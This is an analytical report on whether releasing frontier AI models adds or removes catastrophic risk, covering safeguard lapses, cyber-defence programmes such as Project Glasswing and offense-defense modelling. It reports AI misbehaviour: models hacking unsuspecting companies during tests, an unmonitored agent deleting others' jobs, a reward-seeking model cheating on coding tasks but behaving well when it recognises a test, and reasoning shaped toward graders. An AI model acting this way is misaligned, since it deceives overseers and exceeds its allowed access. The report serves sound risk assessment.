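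For a net-risk claim, the main limit of these ranges, as Mowshowitz reports them, is that they describe the chance of a whole chain of events and do not isolate the marginal risk of releasing Claude. If a release raised each attempt's chance of success by half and changed nothing else, the total at the high end would go from 2% to 3% per decade, an increase of one percentage point. At the low end, the increase would be 0.0025 points. A benefit of 0.2 points from better defences would outweigh the second increase but not the first. The laboratory finding is the same in both cases, but whether the release raises or lowers net risk depends on assumptions about actors and their intentions that no test of the model can settle.

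### How the estimates moved when failures came to light

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In a letter that month, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) described three cases in which Anthropic's models had hacked unsuspecting companies without Anthropic's knowledge. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Some senior staff had argued for "very low" and others for "low".

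That is a sensible reason to raise an estimate, but it's hard to tell how large the change was. Anthropic doesn't strictly define "low" or "very low", so the change could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold. Readers also can't subtract a benefit of 0.2 percentage points from a risk of "low", so a developer that makes a net-risk claim needs to give at least a rough numerical range for each term.

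Anthropic also separately corrected its February risk rating for weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the correction concerned known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now thinks the risk was "low" rather than "very low", because it has since learned of a gap in its safeguards that already existed in February.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers, the filters meant to block help with weapons, did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that a threat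 actor could probably have been hired.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clear misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, although it depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests.

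It is much worse news for the estimate as a whole. A company that missed one gap for eleven months may be missing others, and Anthropic says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If a company makes one serious mistake every four months and takes eleven months on average to find each one, it will usually have two or three that it doesn't know about. The measured average is also likely to be too short, since it leaves out mistakes that are still hidden.

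How Anthropic learned of other failures is not very reassuring. An outside tip told it that contractors had obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without its biological filters for about two weeks. An employee's unmonitored AI agents had access to very sensitive computing resources, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found out when one of them accidentally deleted other people's jobs. While investigating something else, Anthropic noticed that filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data had been set up wrongly for several generations of models.

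After similar trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three hacking incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others. CBS News has since reported a fourth incident.

In the earlier example of a case that might be wrong as a whole, the company gave a 2% chance that an important assumption was false. If it raises that to 10% because of discoveries like these, the total risk rises from 0.11% to about 0.51%, even if none of the failures hurt anyone. These failures don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals, which have published nothing comparable about their own safeguards and may not have looked for failures.

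### The limits of the evidence

Many of the tests behind these estimates have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident in August about its assessment of automated research because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered improvements. When every new model gets nearly full marks, the tests can't distinguish a slight improvement from a large increase in danger.

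Anthropic responded with a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks that a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Current scores are low enough for the test to measure further progress, but the 85% mark is a judgement that no one has checked against a case where a model actually replaced those staff.

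Developers use surveys and interviews to assess what their tests can't measure. Staff who use a model every day can tell, for example, whether it can handle a messy project unsupervised. But they may be biased because they work for the company that developed it, and they may not know how long a task would have taken without it. Some of the interview evidence is also very thin. Anthropic's estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person.

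Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward at almost any cost. The model often cheated on coding tasks that had no honest solution. It cheated much less when the researchers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test called for good behaviour. The version without this training cheated at about the same rate either way. The result shows that a model can have a strong tendency to cheat and still do well on a test for cheating, though not that Anthropic's released models do the same, since Anthropic deliberately trained this one to seek reward.

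Test awareness can greatly weaken a safety case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model passes a behaviour test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.7%. Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them most when the model really is dangerous, which is the case that matters.

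Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic found that it had accidentally let that reasoning influence rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. Anthropic believes that the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. METR's outside *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal text, so it could not independently fill such gaps in the evidence.

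For weapons, the hardest step is estimating real-world harm from a laboratory result. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that capability results need to be converted into risk assessments before they can guide policy, because their implications for society are otherwise unclear. For example, a trial may show that volunteers with a model finish a biology task 1.4 times as fast as those without one. This figure may overstate the danger, because real attackers also need materials, equipment and secrecy. It may also understate the danger, because an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer, and an average across volunteers is little guide to how much the model would help that attacker.

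Small trials can't rule out rare successes. If 40 volunteers try a difficult task with a model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 7%, which is near the top of Anthropic's 1–10% range for a successful attempt.

Developers are sometimes reassured that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on this idea may create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. This one case doesn't prove that an amateur could make a virus, which is a different kind of work, but it is a good reason not to put an amateur's chance of success near zero merely because the work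 takes practical skill.

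## Testing the claim that defenders gain more than attackers

Once a company has put an upper limit on the risk its release adds, it can ask whether the release removes more risk than that. The evidence for such a reduction is greatest in computer security, where a model may help defenders fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

For this to lower catastrophic risk, four things have to be true:

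1. The model finds serious flaws that defenders would otherwise have missed.
2. Defenders get the model before attackers get a comparable one.
3. Defenders repair the flaws faster than attackers exploit them.
4. The repairs prevent harm of catastrophic size.

Companies mostly publish how many flaws their models find. These counts are not evidence of how fast anyone repairs the flaws or what the repairs prevent. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the argument's four steps, given the steps before it, should be only about 41% sure of the whole argument.

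### A repair example

Suppose important software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers with a strong model would find 30% of any left unrepaired. If nobody repairs anything, attackers have 300 flaws to use. If defenders repair 60% of the flaws before attackers get a comparable model, attackers would find 120 of the remaining 400. If defenders repair only 20%, attackers would find 240 of the remaining 800.

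The example assumes that defenders are as likely to repair a flaw attackers would find as any other flaw. It also assumes that a repair reaches every computer at once, which is far too optimistic. After maintainers publish a patch, millions of people have to install it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to learn what the patch fixed. If a quarter of computers stay unpatched, attackers can use all 600 repaired flaws against them, including flaws they would never have found themselves. Since each repaired flaw still works on a quarter of computers, we can count it as a quarter of a flaw. Attackers then have the equivalent of 270 flaws (120 + 0.25 × 600), only slightly fewer than the original 300.

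The benefit also depends on what attackers would have had without the release. If no comparable model would have reached them in the period, and their older tools would have found only 100 flaws, then repairing 60% of those deprives attackers of 60 flaws, not 180. A company that counts 180 is assuming that attackers will soon get a strong model from someone else.

### What Project Glasswing found

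The largest real test of the argument is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give a powerful model to defenders first. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model generally but would offer it, for security work only, to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

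About 50 partners had access at the start of Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic expanded the project in June. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the expansion added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

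The model clearly finds flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity in about their first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's comparison is especially useful because it shows how much the restricted model improved on a tool defenders already had, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

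The security expert Bruce Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its figures. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but readers still have to take most of the partners' results on trust.

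### How many flaws defenders have repaired

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals for this part of the work, so outsiders can follow flaws from discovery to repair. The table combines Anthropic's May update with figures from the Cloud Security Alliance and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

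| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that people checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Flaws they confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Flaws Anthropic disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a recorded fix | 97 | 217 |

(The May figures for checking cover only flaws that the model had rated as serious. Anthropic disclosed more flaws than it had confirmed because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports.)

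Maintainers had recorded fixes for about 6% of the disclosed flaws in May and about 4% in November. The share fell because discovery sped up while repair almost stopped. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. So even if 94% of findings are confirmed, maintainers may think a smaller share is worth fixing.

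EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later, more favourable count of 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. The ledger may have been out of date. Anthropic had already warned in May that it was probably undercounting, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it.

Even the better figure is well below the 20% in the pessimistic version of the repair example, and its denominator leaves out flaws not yet reported to a maintainer. If 94% of all 37,966 candidates are real, maintainers have fixed fewer than 2% of them. At that rate, attackers in the example would still have about 295 of their 300 flaws. This calculation is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because checkers started with the flaws that looked most dangerous, so the repaired ones probably matter more than average.

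Companies that own their code seem to do much better. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used another of its tools to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the difference to customers fixing their own software. Anthropic's 18,000 internal fixes are similar evidence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied to VulnCheck that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Those repairs could be most of the benefit, but outsiders don't know how many flaws those companies found, so they can't calculate what share was repaired.

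The 2,100 patches also weaken the case for crediting Mythos Preview, because the customers made them with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. If defenders can already do that much, a stronger model adds less than its raw count of findings suggests.

The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check findings and design patches. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In October it said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still short of people to check findings. The service offers free scans to projects that sign up, which should at least send reports to maintainers who want them. VulnCheck complains that the service also shifts the checking onto those maintainers.

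### How long the head start lasts

Repairs help most if they are made before attackers have a comparable model. Glasswing's partners got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 30 April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of individual tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, the news site Digital Today reported. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network.

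So Anthropic's technical lead lasted about three weeks. The defenders' head start may have lasted longer, because a rival's safeguards can keep criminals from using its model for attacks. Open-weight models are a better guide to when that protection ends, since users can remove their safeguards. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and the institute has since measured smaller gaps. It cautions that those gaps don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's jump. A six-month lag starting in April would have ended in early October, by which time maintainers had recorded about 200 open-source fixes.

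Attackers may not need to wait for an open model. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview weren't on Glasswing's list of partners, and attackers in other cases have bought illegal access to commercial models from resellers. A company that claims its model gives defenders a six-month head start has to show that it kept attackers from using the model during that time.

Anthropic is planning for a shorter head start for defenders. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual period before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers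 and warns users sooner. But if a maintainer can't finish the patch within 30 days, attackers also learn about a flaw that is still open.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, which would meet the new deadline. That average probably leaves out many of the slowest cases, because most of the flaws had no patch yet.

### What tests on simulated networks show

Attackers with a frontier model could do a lot with the flaws that remain. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

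By December the institute had built a much harder network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models were given only a goal and worked out their own methods. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

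This is close to OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on each machine but no security staff, and no AI responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. In other ways, the test was harder than a real attack might be, since a real attacker could have had a human expert guide the model and could have spent far more than $168.

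A test without active defenders can show that a model no longer needs a skilled person to direct an attack, and how quickly that ability is growing, but not how often the attack would succeed against an organisation that is watching for intruders. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. A model that takes 15.4 hours to complete the attack then has about a 45% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that takes 42.6 hours has about an 11% chance. Both models had a perfect score in the test, but against these defenders the faster one would succeed about four times as often. Even an 11% chance is worrying when each attempt costs $429, because an attacker can afford to try hundreds of networks.

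The test also didn't give anyone a model to defend with, so its results provide no evidence about which side gains more when both have one. They are still strong evidence that unrepaired flaws will become more dangerous once attackers have such models.

### Attacks in practice and repairs that go wrong

Records of real attacks come closer to measuring the balance between attackers and defenders. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). That looked good for defenders, but by 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

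According to the agency, the attackers used cheap open models and illegally resold access, and they exploited only known weaknesses. Withholding one more frontier model would therefore have done little to stop them. A model that finds unknown flaws would also have done little for the defenders, who had failed to deal with known ones. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in and never needed them.

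Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that, in the near future, attackers can automate more freely than defenders. An attack either works or fails, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it, which is slow. But Chismon thinks research could make automated defence safe enough to use, and his agency is building such a system.

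Hurried patching may already have caused an outage. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) on failures between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to its rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Only that outage is evidence of harm from hurried patching, because the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

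Even one failed patch shows that repairs can add risk as well as reduce it, so the calculation should include both effects. If each hurried patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious outage, 600 patches have about a 45% chance of causing at least one. Most organisations recover from outages in hours or days, so the risk of an outage is a poor reason to leave open a flaw that could do lasting damage. That risk does support testing patches for hospitals and power grids before installing them, although testing gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

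There is little evidence that defenders' gains also prevent catastrophes. In Glasswing's best-documented case of prevented harm, a bank stopped a $1.5 million fraudulent transfer with the model's help. Catastrophic harm would more likely come from an attack on something like electricity or water. Suppose that only five of the 1,000 flaws in the repair example could lead to a catastrophe, and that all five are in industrial equipment whose operators install updates once a year. Defenders could repair 60% of the 1,000 flaws but none of those five. Anyone making the claim should therefore count repairs in systems whose failure could kill many people, which Anthropic's public totals don't list separately.

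### When finding more flaws favours defenders

Simple models give one theoretical reason to expect that defenders will eventually gain more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and software attacks in which both sides invest more in the same technology. Growing investment favours attackers at first, then defenders once it is high enough.

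A small invented model shows why this can happen with software. Suppose that attackers and defenders each find a share *q* of *N* flaws, independently of each other, and that defenders repair a share *r* of those they find. Attackers are then left with:

usable flaws = N × q × (1 − r × q)

With 1,000 flaws, the result depends heavily on how much defenders repair:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
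|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 30% | 210 | 255 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 80% | 160 | 480 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. When both find nearly all the flaws, defenders have already repaired most of what attackers discover. Better tools stop helping attackers once q, the share of flaws each side finds, reaches 1/(2r), where r is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. If defenders repair everything they find, that point is 50%. If they repair half or less, better tools always help attackers.

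Recorded repair rates for open-source software range from 4% to 12% of disclosed flaws. On this model, a release that helps both attackers and defenders find flaws would make that software less safe, no matter how much it helps them. The same release could make a company's software safer if the company repairs nearly every flaw found in its own code.

The model leaves out timing. Defenders who get the tool first can find far more flaws than attackers during their head start. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, but two people using the same tool will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who repair quickly, because their repairs cover most of what attackers will find, but it makes slow repairs more dangerous.

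Anthropic's forecast matches the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory. Anthropic expects developers to eventually catch most bugs before they ship their software, and hacking to become much rarer. It also warns of new risks in the meantime, "while vulnerabilities are being rapidly discovered and slowly patched". Anyone who relies on the later gains to argue that a model lowers net risk also has to show that nothing irreversible is likely to happen first.

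### Cryptography and defence without a general release

Defenders can benefit from a model without having access to it. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how the company used an unreleased model to find critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. Because Anthropic did the searching, the software's maintainers needed only the results.

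Two cases from cryptography show this more clearly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no systems needed patching because nobody had deployed it. This was about as easy a repair as defenders could hope for, and it did not depend on general access to the model.

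The second case concerns cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

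Here the repair will take much longer than in HAWK's case, because every organisation that uses the old methods has to replace them. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it won't protect messages that an attacker has already copied and can decrypt later. Keeping the findings secret gives defenders time, although other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Secrecy also leaves foreign governments and companies with less information than the US government, whose intelligence agencies could have uses for an unrepaired weakness.

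These cases are good evidence that a frontier model can help defenders, but they mostly count against general release, because the help came from models kept in-house or, for HAWK, under restricted access. A company defending a general release therefore has to show what public access would add to restricted release plus disclosure. It may well add something, because a developer can't search every hospital's private software, and small organisations seldom get onto a list of vetted partners. But those organisations are also the least able to install patches quickly, so the company would need evidence that they can use the model to repair flaws as well as to find more of them.

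### Why biology is harder

The argument for software doesn't carry over easily to biology. A maintainer can write one patch and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested on people, manufactured and administered. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020. Britain didn't authorise the first vaccine to have completed large trials until that December, even though the work went faster than most experts had thought possible.

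AI can speed up some of this work, but the slow stages limit the gain. Suppose that designing a vaccine takes 60 days, and testing, manufacturing and distributing it take another 300. A model that cuts the design time to 10 days shortens the whole process by 14%, from 360 days to 310. If infections doubled every week with nothing to slow them, one case would become 8 billion in about 33 weeks, or 231 days, well before either vaccine arrived. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and gain immunity, so getting the vaccine 50 days sooner could still save many lives, but it couldn't prevent the epidemic.

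Defenders in biology also have no fixed list of flaws to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result for software depends on defenders finding the same weaknesses that attackers would use and closing them for good. Nobody can make people immune in advance to every possible pathogen, and a vaccine against one leaves attackers free to choose another. Some defences do work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air, good masks and early detection of outbreaks. If countries had enough of these, defenders might reach the favourable part of the curve in biology as well. But releasing a model doesn't put these defences in place, and attackers could use the model during the years it takes to do so.

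Developers don't appear to rely on defensive benefits when they argue about biological risk. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview concludes, "with substantial uncertainty", that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even under a general release. To show that a release lowers biological risk, a company would need further evidence, such as a shorter time from a new pathogen's discovery to a widely available treatment. That gain would have to outweigh whatever the model added to a risk already estimated to be as high as 1 in 50 per decade. The company would also have to explain why the public needs the model's full biological abilities, when there are few enough vaccine laboratories for it to vet each one.

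## Testing the claim that release speeds up safety research

A release that does little for defenders could still lower risk by helping researchers learn to make later, more dangerous models safe. Researchers might study the model, have it do research for them, or learn from failures that appear when people use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use inside the company, argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but warns against assuming safety will keep pace with capability.

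A company can do much of this research without releasing the model, because it can study and use the finished model in-house. The release deserves credit only for what it adds beyond internal use and access for selected outside researchers.

### Studying the model and putting it to work

The company's own researchers can study the model's weights, training data and internal computations. Releasing the model to the public through the company's servers adds a great many researchers, but they see little more than its answers.

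Selected outsiders can see far more. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster.

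After a general release, people who study the model can usually publish without the developer's permission, and sceptics can repeat their experiments. This advantage is greatest when the developer publishes the weights, but then the developer can't withdraw the model if researchers find something alarming.

When the model does the safety research itself, the developer can start before any release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They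 worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but the cost was still low.

The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. It is also weak evidence for release, since Anthropic ran the agents itself. General release would let universities and nonprofits try similar projects, which matters if good safety ideas often come from outside the large companies. But it would help everyone trying to build more capable AI just as much. Giving access only to selected safety groups would keep much of the benefit while giving less help to those developers.

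### Why faster safety research is not enough

Suppose that, at today's pace, AI capable of causing a catastrophe is *T* years away and the safety work needed to control it will take *S* years. If capability research speeds up by a factor of *c* and safety research by a factor of *s*, then:

margin = T/c − S/s

The margin is the time between the end of the safety work and the arrival of the danger. With T = 6 and S = 5:

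| Capability speed-up (c) | Safety speed-up (s) | Danger arrives after | Safety work ends after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 2 | 3 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 2 | 2 years | 2.5 years | −0.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

Doubling the speed of safety research can leave people better or worse off, depending on how much capability research speeds up. If capability research doubles in speed, safety research has to become 2.5 times as fast to preserve the one-year margin. If capability research becomes six times as fast, the danger arrives after one year, and no speed-up in safety research can preserve that margin.

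AI mostly doesn't speed up legislatures or long trials, which makes a shorter margin matter more. Suppose two of the five years of safety work are spent waiting for such processes, and AI doubles the speed of only the other three. The safety work then takes 3.5 years. If capability research has also doubled in speed, the danger arrives after three years, six months before the work is finished.

Much of the speed-up may happen whether or not the company releases its model. Suppose internal use has already doubled both *s* and *c*, leaving a margin of half a year. If a release then raises *s* to 2.2 by helping outside safety researchers, and *c* to 2.1 by helping everyone else, the margin grows by about a month. If *c* also rises to 2.2, the margin ends up just over two weeks shorter than it was before the release. A claimant who credits the release with doubling the speed of safety research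 is counting work that the company would have done anyway.

Holding one model back may not slow capability research much, either. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power allotted to the Astra-class training runs in OpenAI's analysis fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

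### How far AI speeds up research

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI agents can do much more of the companies' research than a few months earlier. OpenAI's figures below come from a November update, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share of work that Claude leads comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the other Anthropic figures come from *When AI builds itself*.

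| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: success without help on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: speed-up of code that trains a small model | about 3× (May 2025) | about 52× (April 2026) |
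| Anthropic: share of research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation could explain some of its gains. Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running models and serving them to users. Anthropic's estimate of the share that Claude leads relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

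Extra output doesn't translate directly into progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

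METR's own estimate is much smaller than either figure. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version, the company said it had plausibly passed that mark.

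The gap between eight times the code and about twice the progress is roughly what one would expect if work piles up at the stages AI hasn't sped up. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI had a similar problem with mathematics. The day after publishing an internal model's results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

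METR's figure is the closest available estimate of *c*, although it covers one company and doesn't isolate the effect of a release. If *c* is 1.9 in the six-year example, safety research has to become about 2.3 times as fast to keep the one-year margin. The required speed-up rises from 1.1 to 4.7 times as *c* goes from 1.1 to 2.9, the two ends of METR's range.

None of these figures gives a value for *s*. OpenAI comes nearest to separating the two kinds of work, reporting that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute rise in any research area it tracked. But workweeks measure effort, and OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so each person could be working no faster than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of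 AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing power, which could at least show how much goes to safety if they report that share separately.

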